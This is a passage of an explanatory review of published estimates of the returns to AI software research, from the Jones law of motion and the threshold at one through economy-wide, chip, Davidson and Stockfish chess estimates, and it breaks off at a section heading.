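# Published estimates of the returns to AI software research, 2021 to 2026

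## What the parameter measures and why one is the dividing line

Progress in AI comes from hardware, meaning more and better chips, and from software. In the literature, software covers everything else that goes into an AI system: training algorithms, model architectures, data, refinements after the main training run, and the programs that connect a finished model to tools. Better software lets a developer reach the same performance with less computing power, or higher performance with the same computing power.

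Until recently, human researchers produced nearly all of these improvements, but AI systems now do a growing share of the work. If AI systems did all of it, better software would have the same effect as a larger and more able research staff, which would then produce still better software. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965 and expected it to cause an "intelligence explosion." Recent writers have concentrated on the narrower case of a software intelligence explosion, in which software improvements alone drive a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress while hardware stays fixed. They focus on software because chips take years to design and manufacture, whereas a developer can put improved software to work almost at once.

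The parameter r, the returns to software research, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. In the standard model, the loop speeds up if r is above one and slows down if r is below one. Since 2021, economists and forecasters have published estimates both above and below one.

### The feedback loop in miniature

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the mechanism with a toy case. A fixed stock of computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. The easiest ideas are found first, so the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four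 and a half months to write eighteen. The software keeps improving, but each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before.

Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. Two researchers finish the three papers in a month and a half, and four researchers finish the next four and a half in just over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so in theory an infinite number of doublings fit into eight months.

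Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The difference lies in how fast the work per doubling grows compared with the workforce, which doubles each time. If the work also exactly doubles, the two effects cancel and the pace stays constant. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, uses the labels "foom" and "fizzle" for the accelerating and the slowing case in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*

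### The Jones law of motion

Economists already had a formula for this kind of race. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to describe total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for estimating the formula's parameters, write it as

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

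The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of A, the quality of AI software. I is the research input at a given moment, measured by staff, authors, test runs, money, or some other gauge of effort, depending on the estimate. The constant θ sets the overall speed and does not affect whether progress accelerates.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to effort applied at the same time. Doubling the research staff multiplies the pace by 2^λ, so the pace doubles if λ is one but rises by only about 41% if λ is 0.5. The exponent is below one when people working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts or wait for one another's results, which economists call "stepping on toes".

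The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate that a given number of researchers can sustain by 2^β. If β were zero, a constant number of researchers would produce steady exponential growth, as in Paul Romer's 1990 growth model. If β is above zero, the growth rate they produce falls over time, and only a growing research effort can maintain it.

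The returns to software research are the ratio of the two exponents:

r = λ/β

Solving the equation shows why this ratio is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. When λ equals one, the law implies that the increase in A^β is proportional to the total research done so far. Once software is far beyond its starting level, A is roughly proportional to that total raised to the power 1/β, which is r. Doubling the total therefore multiplies A by about 2^r, which is r doublings. Because the input is cumulative, software is not expected to double as soon as a laboratory doubles its staff. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give the example that 200 people working for a year supply twice the cumulative input of 100 people working for a year.

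### Reading r off two growth rates

Most estimates of r rest on a shortcut. Suppose software and research input both grow at steady exponential rates, g_A and g_I. The left-hand side of the Jones law is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too. The drag from harder ideas, which grows at the rate β g_A, has to cancel exactly against the push from extra effort, which grows at the rate λ g_I. Hence λ g_I = β g_A, and

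r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

If the number of researchers doubles every 18 months while software efficiency doubles every 12 months, r is 1.5. This calculation doesn't require the values of λ or β or detailed historical data, which is why it is popular in a field where good time series are rare.

Erdil and his colleagues prove that the ratio works even without steady exponential growth, provided that research input keeps rising and λ is large. When λ is small, the ratio can be misleading. In realistic cases, they found that it can differ from more careful statistical estimates by a factor of three or more.

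Better statistics cannot correct for the wrong input series. The number of researchers in a narrow, young field usually grows faster than the number in a broad one, because it starts from a lower base, so using it gives a lower r for the same record of progress. Omitting an input that also grew, such as computing power for experiments, raises r, because the calculation credits researchers with gains that the computing power helped to produce. The resulting estimate is too high for a world in which computing power stays fixed.

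### Why the threshold sits at one

During the period that supplies the data, research input grew mainly because companies and universities hired more people. Full automation would change where the input comes from. Let A measure how many AI researchers of a given ability a fixed amount of computing power can run. Research input is then proportional to A, or I = kA, with the constant k depending on the stock of hardware. Putting kA in place of I in the Jones law gives

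(1/A) dA/dt = θ k^λ A^(λ − β)

As software improves, the growth rate rises if λ − β is positive and declines if it is negative. Since r is λ/β, the growth rate rises when r > 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include academics and staff of several AI companies, derives the threshold in the same way.

When r is exactly one, software grows exponentially. Below one, it still grows without limit, but only as a power of time. With λ at one and r at 0.7, for example, the power is about 2.3. Above one, growth follows a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026) remarks in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that no one in the field seems to expect this literally. A hyperbola can describe the early and middle parts of a process well and fail before the end, just as an exponential curve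 describes a young population until it runs short of food.

The threshold of one assumes that research input grows in proportion to A. If the effective number of researchers grew only as the square root of A, r would have to exceed two for progress to accelerate. Additional channels of feedback can lower the threshold. Erdil and colleagues model a whole economy in which growing output also pays for more capital, and growth there becomes explosive when r plus α exceeds one, where α is the exponent on capital in production. If α is one third, r only has to exceed two thirds. An estimate of r therefore has to be compared with the threshold for the loop in question, which is one for software on fixed hardware with labour as the only input.

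### How doubling times change

The distance of r from one governs how sharply progress speeds up or slows down. With λ equal to one, software is proportional to cumulative work raised to the power r, so a doubling of software requires cumulative work to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling thus takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous one. Twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

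2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Forethought uses r = 0.7 and r = 3 as illustrations, starting from a doubling time of one month. At r = 0.7, each doubling requires about 2.7 times the work of the last and takes about 35% longer. At r = 3, each doubling requires 1.26 times the work of the last and takes about 37% less time.

| Doubling of software | Days at r = 0.7 | Days at r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
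| Second | 41 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 8 |
| Fifth | 100 | 5 |
| All five | 300 | 74 |

At r = 3, all the doublings after the fifth would happen within the next eight days if nothing intervened, whereas at r = 0.7 the sixth alone would take more than four months.

Even in the slow column, software doubles five times in ten months, which makes it 32 times better. Forethought judged this roughly comparable to a year's improvement in the leading AI systems at the time of writing, from software, better chips and higher spending combined. The improvement would also start from systems that could already do all AI research. An r below one therefore rules out sustained acceleration but still allows a year or so of very rapid change. How rapid depends on the starting speed, which r does not determine. The one-month figure is a guess. Forethought put the software doubling time in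 early 2025 at about six months and supposed that a huge automated workforce might cut it to a month or two.

When λ differs from one, the factor becomes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). The threshold stays at r = 1, but a λ below one brings the factor closer to one, so progress speeds up or slows down more gradually. With λ at 0.5, each doubling at r = 3 takes 79% as long as the last, compared with 63% when λ is one. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 16% longer than the last, compared with 35% when λ is one.

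A high λ has the reverse effect, which matters for at least one prominent projection. Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, averages of earlier estimates for three areas of AI research. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and if the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. A λ of 1.40 is hard to reconcile with the usual interpretation, in which duplicated effort keeps λ at or below one. With λ at one and the same r of about 1.39, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold rise would take about 23 months. Progress would still accelerate, so that conclusion is more secure than the projected timetable.

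### What the threshold takes for granted

The derivation assumes full automation. If some research tasks still need people, the total input no longer grows in proportion to A, and the human tasks can slow progress on the rest. Companies have not reached full automation, but they are moving towards it quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI systems did 1% of the company's research and development work on their own, with only broad human supervision, in March 2026 and 26% by August.

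Assuming fixed hardware understates the case for acceleration in one respect, since companies would presumably keep buying chips and research input would then grow faster than software alone could make it grow. But the simple model also assumes that labour is the only input that matters, and researchers need computing power to run experiments. If hardware is fixed and better software does not greatly reduce the computing power those experiments need, the model overstates the case for acceleration, as Epoch AI warned when it presented the threshold. Some later estimates scale r down to allow for this.

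The meaning of A also depends on which kind of efficiency is measured. Inference efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, translates directly into a number of AI researchers. Much of the available data is on training efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to that level, and treating gains in training efficiency as equivalent to extra researchers requires a further assumption. The use of r also varies between papers, and Ord uses it for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β.

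The value of r cannot stay constant forever, because software on a given machine must eventually approach some physical or computational limit, and returns will worsen on the way. Davidson and Houlden represent this by subtracting a fixed amount from r at every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the limit. Under their rule, a process that begins with r at 1.5 stops accelerating after a third of the possible doublings. They acknowledge that the true decline could be gentler or steeper. An r above one at the moment of automation therefore supports a prediction only about early progress, and how long that early period lasts depends on how far software is from its limit, which nobody has measured.

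The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but a new system has to be designed and often trained before it can contribute. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of trips fit before any given date, so software cannot reach infinity however large the gain from each trip. Growth may still be faster than exponential. At r = 3 the limit would take effect early, because a five-day doubling requires improvements to reach the AI researchers within days, while a frontier training run can last three months or more. Forethought suggests that developers could reduce the delay by relying on changes that need no full retraining, or by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. For example, a thirtyfold gain could make training three times faster and still leave a factor of ten for a more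 capable model.

The least certain assumption may be the form of the law itself. Forethought defends it partly by analogy with manufacturing, where the costs of products such as solar panels have fallen by a roughly constant proportion with each doubling of cumulative production, but concedes that some other relationship might fit AI research better. The choice matters at the extremes. Ord shows that if dA/dt were proportional to A log A, A would grow faster than any exponential but would not reach infinity in finite time. Existing data cannot easily settle which form is right because, as Chan and colleagues note, economists have checked models of this family against growth rates of a few per cent a year, far below those a software intelligence explosion would involve.

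## The whole economy, computer chips and Davidson's first figure for software

Economists estimated r for farms, chip makers and the American economy before anyone estimated it for AI. The main source is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones (who devised the law of motion) and colleagues. They compared research effort with results in several industries and in the United States as a whole, and found that effort had risen steeply while each researcher achieved less and less.

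### The American economy

To measure research input in the United States, they took investment in intellectual property from the national accounts and divided it by a researcher's wage. To approximate that wage, they used the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, according to Erdil and colleagues. The result is an effective number of researchers, which does not rise merely because salaries do. A count of full-time researchers gave them very similar results. They measure output by total factor productivity, and define research productivity as its growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers.

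Research effort in the United States has grown about twentyfold since the 1930s, yet productivity now grows more slowly than it did then. Bloom and his colleagues express the decline as a value of β by assuming that λ equals one. Under the Jones law, research productivity is then θA^(−β), so it falls by about β per cent whenever A rises by 1%. This gives

β = (rate of decline of research productivity) / (growth rate of A)

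For the American economy, β is about 3.1, so r is 1/3.1, or about 0.32. Doubling cumulative research therefore raises productivity by about 25%, and doubling productivity takes more than eight times as much cumulative research. If AI software behaved the same way, progress from a software feedback loop on fixed hardware would soon slow to almost nothing, because each doubling would take more than four times as long as the one before.

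The figure depends somewhat on the wage series used to convert spending into researchers. If the wage rises one percentage point a year faster, research input grows more slowly, β falls to 2.5 and r rises to 0.4, which is still far below one.

Erdil and his colleagues, all at Epoch AI, estimated r again from the same data for 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year over that period and research input by 5.15%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. They then fitted a version of the Jones law that allows for random fluctuations and does not fix λ at one. The best fit had λ at 1.33 and β at 5.42, for an r of 0.245. The simple division therefore already accounts for most of the gap between 0.32 and 0.245.

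To test how firm this result was, they refitted the model to 100 artificial datasets (bootstrapping). In six of them, λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Without those six, the median r was 0.251, with a standard error of 0.056. The published 0.32 is about 1.2 standard errors higher, so the two estimates are roughly consistent.

The replication casts more doubt on the assumption behind both numbers. Research input and productivity rose together so steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, that the 67 annual observations are about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent ones would be. The ratio of the two can still be estimated, but only if λ is above zero, and Erdil and his colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero at the usual 5% level. On these data alone, research as they measured it may have had no effect on American productivity. Most economists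 would find that hard to believe, but they would need other evidence to reject it. Productivity also fell between 1976 and 1983, and since a stock of ideas doesn't normally shrink, something besides research evidently affects productivity.

### Why computer chips give a much higher figure

Bloom and his colleagues found the same pattern of rising effort in narrower fields. The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. American crop yields rose by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research aimed at raising them grew by a factor of 6 to 24, depending on the crop. In medicine, Bloom's team compared new drug approvals with pharmaceutical research spending, and years of life saved with the number of publications and clinical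 trials. Research productivity fell there too, but a count of new drugs can't be converted simply into r, because it isn't a level of efficiency that compounds from year to year.

Dividing growth rates makes the other cases comparable. The crop rows below combine average yield growth with the fastest and slowest research growth among the crops. The last row uses figures from Tom Davidson's work on AI.

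| Measure of output | Output growth per year | Research growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity, 1948–2014 | 1.41% | 5.15% | 0.27 |
| Crop yields, fastest research growth | 1.5% | 7.9% | 0.19 |
| Crop yields, slowest research growth | 1.5% | 4.5% | 0.33 |
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 35% | 6.7% | 5.2 |
| Computing power per dollar, recent | 25% | 5% | 5 |

The research column varies little. Chip makers had to expand their research effort slightly faster than the economy as a whole did, so by the measure that Bloom and his colleagues emphasise, research productivity fell at least as fast in chips as in the whole economy. Nearly all the difference in r comes from output, which grew about 25 times as fast for chips as for the economy. Ideas about chips became harder to find each year, but r depends on how much harder they became with each doubling of transistor density,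 and that increase was small.

Part of this contrast comes from the choice of units. If a chip's usefulness rose only with the square root of its transistor count, the same research would yield half as many doublings of usefulness as of transistor count, and r would be 2.6 instead of 5.2. Raising A to any power multiplies r by that power. Erdil and his colleagues note that it may be unclear whether a raw series, its logarithm or its exponential should count as A.

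Total factor productivity is a heavily compressed unit in this sense, because a vast improvement in chips adds only a little to the efficiency of an economy that also includes hospitals and building sites. A software feedback loop restricts the choice of unit, because the threshold of one holds only if A is proportional to the number of AI researchers that fixed hardware can run. Computing power per dollar is close to that kind of quantity, but total factor productivity is far from it.

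However, the figure of five for chips probably overstates the returns to chip research. Bloom and his colleagues assembled the research spending of dozens of semiconductor firms, but advances in optics, materials and design software also improved chips. They gave up on a similar study of the falling price of light because they could not construct a series that covered all the relevant research. The price of computing can also fall because factories produce on a larger scale. If these other contributions grew faster than the firms' own research, the simple ratio overstates the returns to that research.

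### Davidson gives software its own value

Davidson first looked at AI's effect on the whole economy, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. The report used economy-wide returns to research and considered growth of 30% a year or more. Low returns are a much smaller obstacle for the whole economy, because reinvested output lowers the threshold for r. If machines can do all the work, the threshold approaches zero, and an r of 0.3 is more than enough. Reinvestment does not lower the threshold for a loop confined to software on fixed hardware.

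*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with a median of about three years. Progress depends on the effective compute in the largest training run, which is the product of spending on computing power, the amount of computing power a dollar buys, and the quality of the software. Davidson fitted one Jones-type growth model to the history of hardware and another to the history of software. Each doubling of cumulative research spending produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, but only about 1.25 doublings of software quality.

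Progress depends on cumulative research spending, so a burst of investment speeds it up only gradually. Davidson supposed that annual spending on hardware research, which had been growing at about 5% a year, suddenly began to grow at 17%. With r at five, computing power per dollar would eventually grow at 85% a year, but cumulative spending would take about eight years to reach 10% annual growth. For software, Davidson expected cumulative spending to grow at 25% a year once investors and governments grasped the value of advanced AI. An r of 1.25 then gives software growth of 31% a year, or a doubling every 2.2 years.

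The value of 1.25 has weaker support than the value for chips. Most measurements of algorithms in particular domains showed efficiency doubling every one to two years, but Davidson assumed a doubling time of 2.5 years. This followed Bio Anchors, an earlier Open Philanthropy framework, on the view that algorithms for training general AI improve more slowly than those for narrow tasks. Doubling every 2.5 years means growing about 28% a year. An r of 1.25 then implies that research input grew about 22% a year, close to the 20% that Davidson gives for the recent growth of software spending.

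The estimate of r depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. With the same research input, a doubling time of two years gives an r of about 1.6, and one year gives 3.1. When discussing what would follow human-level AI, Davidson describes software as already doubling roughly once a year. The main forecast's more cautious assumption therefore makes r 2.5 times lower than this one-year figure would.

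An error in the input could have the opposite effect. If software doubles every 2.5 years, r falls below one once real research input grows by more than 28% a year, only six percentage points above the rate implied by Davidson's estimate. Davidson called the estimate of spending growth "shaky", and he had little evidence to base it on. In the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, he put annual spending on software workers for leading AI systems at $10 billion to $100 billion. He reached this range by taking DeepMind's spending of roughly $1 billion a year and guessing that the whole field spent 10 to 100 times as much. The same document describes its investment projections as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". An error in the level of spending does not affect r if the growth rate is right, but the growth rate is unlikely to be known precisely when the level is uncertain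 by a factor of ten.

Whether software progress accelerates depends on more than the 1.25 figure, even if that figure is exactly right. With λ equal to one and research labour as the only input, 1.25 implies a gentle acceleration, in which each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. Davidson's full model also counts computing power for experiments as an input to software research, which would weaken even that acceleration if hardware were fixed.

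### The economy-wide figure as a prior

The 0.3 estimate comes from decades of national statistics, while the 1.25 estimate comes from a rough calculation about a young field. A cautious reader might treat the national figure as a prior, the estimate held before looking at the particular case, and adjust it only a little for the weak software data. In 2024, Epoch AI compared estimates of 0.32 and 0.25 for the economy with its own estimates for several kinds of software, most of them above one. It took the gap as a sign that returns in software are high.

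The wider someone's prior, the more the software data should shift their estimate. As an illustration, we can suppose that Davidson's 1.25 could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.5 in either direction, since the choice of doubling time alone makes that much difference. We can treat that factor as one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale and start from a prior with a median of 0.3.

- If the prior treats a factor of 1.5 as one standard deviation, the updated median is 0.38 and the probability that r exceeds one is below 1%.
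- If the prior treats a factor of four as one standard deviation, the updated median is about 0.8 and the probability that r exceeds one is about 40%.

The same weak evidence barely changes the estimate under the narrow prior but changes it substantially under the wide one. The standard error of 0.056 measures uncertainty about the average for the American economy, so it doesn't justify using the narrow prior for a single technology. Predicting r for one technology also requires knowing how much r varies between technologies. It is about 0.2 for the crop with the fastest growth in research and about 5 for chips, a ratio of more than 25 to one. That spread makes the wide prior much easier to defend, although part of the spread reflects the choice of units.

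The fields that economists have studied are also not a random sample. Bloom and his colleagues say they chose theirs mainly because matching data on inputs and results existed. Fields with a clear and rapidly improving measure of performance are the easiest to study, so chips and software benchmarks may overstate returns in research generally. The best reason to give the national average some weight is that it includes the fields no one would have picked. Growth in the wider economy also depends on opening new fields when old ones are exhausted. AI research might need to do the same, and a benchmark that follows one established task would not measure the effort required.

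However, national productivity may understate what researchers achieve. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a 2025 essay in Asterisk, argues that markets are to blame for slow productivity growth. An invention raises productivity only after firms have adopted and sold it, and the essay cites evidence that less productive American firms have gained market share at the expense of more productive ones. It also reports work by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who linked census records of firms to patents. They found that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by about 50% since 1977, though the data were too variable to be sure it had risen at all. Firms also produced three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar, defined as patents whose text differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones.

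If this account is right, 0.3 is too low a starting point for AI software, because a laboratory that finds a more efficient training method can use it in its next model without having to win customers from a slower rival. But the patent evidence does not give a replacement value. Changes in patent law can change the number of patents even when research stays the same. More fundamentally, a constant number of ideas per researcher fits several values of r. If each idea adds a fixed amount to A, then β equals one, and r is one when λ is one. If each idea adds a fixed percentage, β is zero and r has no finite value. Choosing between these values would require knowing how much each patent improved the technology, which productivity statistics were meant to measure.

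Market failures also cannot explain the record in chips. Transistor density is a physical measurement that does not depend on which firm gains customers, yet keeping it growing at the same rate still took 18 times the research effort. Asterisk accepts this as evidence that something has become harder. Returns therefore diminish even in a field with an r of about five, and AI software could have a high r even if ideas became harder to find.

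The hardware record is a more natural comparison for software efficiency than national productivity is, since both measure how much useful computation a developer gets for a given amount of money. Epoch AI notes that the two have improved at similar rates. In Davidson's figures, too, computing power per dollar grows at about 25% a year and software efficiency at about 28%. His estimate of returns is five for hardware and 1.25 for software almost entirely because research input grew at about 5% a year for hardware and more than 20% for software. Software's input may have grown faster partly because the field is young and started from a low base, which would explain part of the gap. But Epoch AI suggests that better hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms, some of which then make software more efficient. If so, some of the software progress behind the 1.25 is due to better chips,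 and the figure overstates the returns to software research.

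## Computer chess: the estimate with the best data

Davidson had to guess how fast research input into software was growing, but Erdil and colleagues used public records from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers develop in the open. The project records how much playing strength its updates add and how many tests its developers run each day. The resulting r is 0.825. Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than its estimates for four other kinds of software, whose medians all exceed one.

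### Turning playing strength into computing power

Chess programs, like chess players, have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a match. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64%. Developers test changes to the chess program Stockfish on Fishtest, a system that plays the modified program against the existing one on volunteers' computers. Measuring small differences in strength accurately typically takes tens of thousands of games, according to the Stockfish documentation.

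The Jones law needs a measure of efficiency that multiplies, whereas Elo points add up. But a faster computer also makes a chess program stronger, so every Elo gain corresponds to some increase in computing power. Erdil and colleagues use the conversion

efficiency multiplier = exp(ΔE / 143)

where ΔE is the gain in Elo points. Under this rule, about 99 points count as a doubling of A. For example, Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 points on its predecessor, the equivalent of about 38% more computing power. The conversion yields 255 observations of A from 2013 onwards. For the research input I, they took the number of tests that Fishtest completed each day.

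### A law of motion that allows for luck

In the basic form of the Jones law, the same effort from the same starting point always produces the same progress. Stockfish's progress has been less regular, with many small fluctuations and one large jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. In the fast test games reported in Stockfish's *Useful data*, the first release with the network was 174 to 217 points stronger than the release before it, depending on the opening positions. The previous release had gained only 24 to 32 points.

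To allow for luck, Erdil and his colleagues start from the solution of the Jones law between two dates:

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ ∫ I^λ dt

The integral grows faster when people do more research. If λ is 0.4, doubling the number of tests makes it grow about 32% faster. In the basic law, A^β rises by the same amount for each unit increase in the integral. In the stochastic version, it rises by a random amount each time, and only the average follows the basic law.

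The model draws these random amounts from stable distributions, a family that includes the bell curve but also allows rare, large upward jumps. Under a bell curve, the simplest assumption, a jump like the one in 2020 would be practically impossible, and fitting the model to it could distort the estimates of λ and β. The data determine how rare large jumps are, but simulations of the fitted model still seldom produce one as large as Stockfish's.

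They then estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood. For any trial values of λ, β and the other parameters, the model gives a probability for each observed change in efficiency, given the tests run in the meantime. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole record, and a computer searches for the values that maximize it.

The method can separate λ from β here because testing and efficiency did not rise in lockstep, whereas research and productivity in the American economy did. Faster progress during periods of heavy testing suggests a higher λ, while smaller gains from the same number of tests as the program improves suggest a higher β.

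### An estimate just below one

| Parameter | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

Doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31%, while each doubling of efficiency cuts the rate of progress from a given number of tests by about 28%. If the error in r is normally distributed, the 95% interval is about 0.53 to 1.12, and r has roughly a 12% chance of exceeding one. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence against runaway acceleration, provided AI research resembles work on chess engines.

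With λ this low, the difference between acceleration and slowdown would be hard to notice at first. In a software feedback loop with the fitted values, each doubling would take about 6% longer than the one before. If r were 1.12 and λ stayed the same, each doubling would take about 3% less time than the one before.

The Stockfish data also provide better evidence than the American data that research input matters at all. A likelihood-ratio test comparing the best fit with the best fit when λ is zero gives a p-value of 0.004 for Stockfish and 0.13 for the American economy. Erdil and colleagues also fitted both versions to the first 80% of the observations and tried them on the rest. The version with a role for testing made the later observations about 16 times as probable as the other version did. They chose the 80% cutoff to include the 2020 jump in the first part, because with an earlier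 cutoff the comparison would have depended mostly on which version happened to allow for larger jumps.

They still describe the evidence as weak, partly because a different model could overturn it. The estimates can change substantially depending on the assumed form of the randomness, for instance whether research done at the same time shares the same luck. The standard error of 0.15 does not include the uncertainty from this choice.

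The other problem is endogeneity, meaning that the amount of research may depend on how promising the work looks. If volunteers run more tests when good ideas are plentiful, testing and progress will rise together even if the extra tests contribute little, and the estimate of λ will be too high. If they run more tests when they are stuck, the estimate will be too low. Economists usually deal with this by finding an instrument, something that changes the amount of research but has no other effect on progress. One example might be a company lending the project servers for unrelated reasons. Erdil and his colleagues found no convincing instrument with enough data.

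### The exchange rate between Elo and speed

The standard error also leaves out any error in converting Elo points to computing power, and such an error could move r across the threshold. The conversion constant of 143 matches a rule in Stockfish's *Useful data* that a 1% speedup is worth 1.43 Elo points in games with a minute per player plus 0.6 seconds per move. The developers recommend that rule only for speedups below about 5%, but the estimate of r applies it to a decade of improvement.

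The same page reports a match between two copies of the program, in which the copy given eight times as long to think was 218 points stronger. That is about 73 points per doubling of computing power, instead of 99. Using 73 points for every doubling is the same as raising A to the power 1.36, so the best estimate of r becomes about 1.13. The estimate is above one if a doubling adds fewer than about 82 points.

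Comparing versions suggests an even larger discrepancy. In the longer games, Stockfish 17 is about 164 points stronger than Stockfish 14 from one set of opening positions, which converts to a threefold gain in efficiency. Stockfish developers estimate that the older version would need about 16 times as much thinking time to match the newer one. In shorter games it would need only about six times as much. The efficiency gain therefore depends on how much computing power the program uses, and no single series for A can fully capture it.

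Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that this is a general problem in measuring software, and they chose their constant on the advice of a major Stockfish contributor. Even so, these measurements suggest that the chance that r exceeds one for chess is higher than the estimated 12%.

### Why dividing growth rates gives 2.4

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.4, nearly three times the maximum-likelihood estimate.

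The ratio is too high here because efficiency and testing were not yet growing steadily together, so part of the progress came from continuing research at the existing level. If the number of tests had stayed constant, Stockfish would still have improved, and dividing its rate of improvement by an input growth rate of zero would have given an infinite r.

The fitted values allow a rough check on how much this matters. Suppose that testing grew smoothly at 23% a year for ten years and that luck played no part. If the number of tests had instead stayed at its initial level, efficiency growth would still have averaged about 45% a year, only somewhat below the actual 55%. The simple ratio attributes all 55% to the growth in testing. With r at 0.825, a 23% annual increase in tests could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run. Stockfish's efficiency grew faster because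 the program started with many easy improvements still to find, relative to the amount of testing.

A low λ makes the problem worse because the starting point matters for longer. With λ at 0.39, the quiet early years count for almost as much as the busy later ones, whereas with a high λ the busiest recent years would account for most of the accumulated research input. Simple ratios from other young fields may be too high for the same reason, but the size of the error in chess cannot be used as a general correction.

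### Test runs as research input

Even a perfect estimate for Stockfish would measure the return on tests, each of which combines a developer's idea with the computing power to try it. The Stockfish 16 announcement mentions tests on tens of thousands of processor cores, and a later announcement calls reliable testing resources "key for the progress of the engine."

In a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, automated developers could submit thousands of extra ideas, but the computing power for testing would stay the same, so most of those ideas would have to wait in a queue. A more efficient Stockfish would not automatically reduce the computing power needed for each test, because Fishtest allots each program a set amount of time per game. The developers might compensate by choosing better ideas or designing more informative tests. Unless they did so to a large extent, 0.825 would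 overstate the returns to research labour alone.

The count also treats all tests as equal, although some use more computing power than others. Detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many games, so the computing power per test may have to rise as the remaining improvements get smaller. The count also omits work done outside the Stockfish project. Stockfish's developers have used data from Leela, another chess program, and their largest single gain came from neural networks, which were not invented for chess. Including such contributions could raise or lower the growth rate of research input.

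Chess has one clear advantage as a model for AI research, which is that the Stockfish series measures how efficiently a program runs. This is closer to what the threshold of one requires than data on training efficiency. However, chess developers work towards one precise goal and can test a change without a long and expensive training run. AI developers want systems that do many things well, including things that are hard to score. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, warned that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones, in which case chess would give an optimistic estimate for AI research. But AI research is also much broader than chess and may offer more ways around an obstacle. The chess data cannot show which difference matters more.

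### Progress in Go without an estimate of r

Go programs also improved quickly, gaining about one stone a year for three decades, according to Grace. A stone is a unit of handicap given to the weaker player. Doubling a program's computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. Better hardware seemed to account for about half of all progress, which would leave about half for software. Grace says that individuals, pairs and university teams wrote most of the programs, but gives no figures for how their combined effort changed over time.

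A later OpenAI study of training efficiency, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), estimated that AlphaZero needed eight times less computing power to reach the same level at Go as AlphaGo Zero, a system from about a year earlier. AlphaZero's full training run used an estimated 4.4 times less computing power than AlphaGo Zero's, and it matched the older system after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. At that rate, efficiency doubled every four months, but Hernandez and Brown caution that the figure reflects a short period and mostly the work of one research group.

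Nobody appears to have published a value of r based on either rate, and Erdil and colleagues did not include Go among their cases. The main obstacle is that there is no matching series for research input. By the simple ratio, the AlphaZero result implies an r below one only if research input grew more than eightfold in that year. But the same ratio was almost three times too high for Stockfish, and a single year of progress by one team is not enough data to estimate the error.

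## Computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming

Most software lacks a record as detailed as Stockfish's. Researchers usually know only how much efficiency improved over a decade or two, which gives a single average growth rate. Erdil and colleagues used such rates to estimate r for computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. Their central estimates range from about 1.1 to 3.5, compared with 0.825 for chess.

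### Four fields and their growth rates

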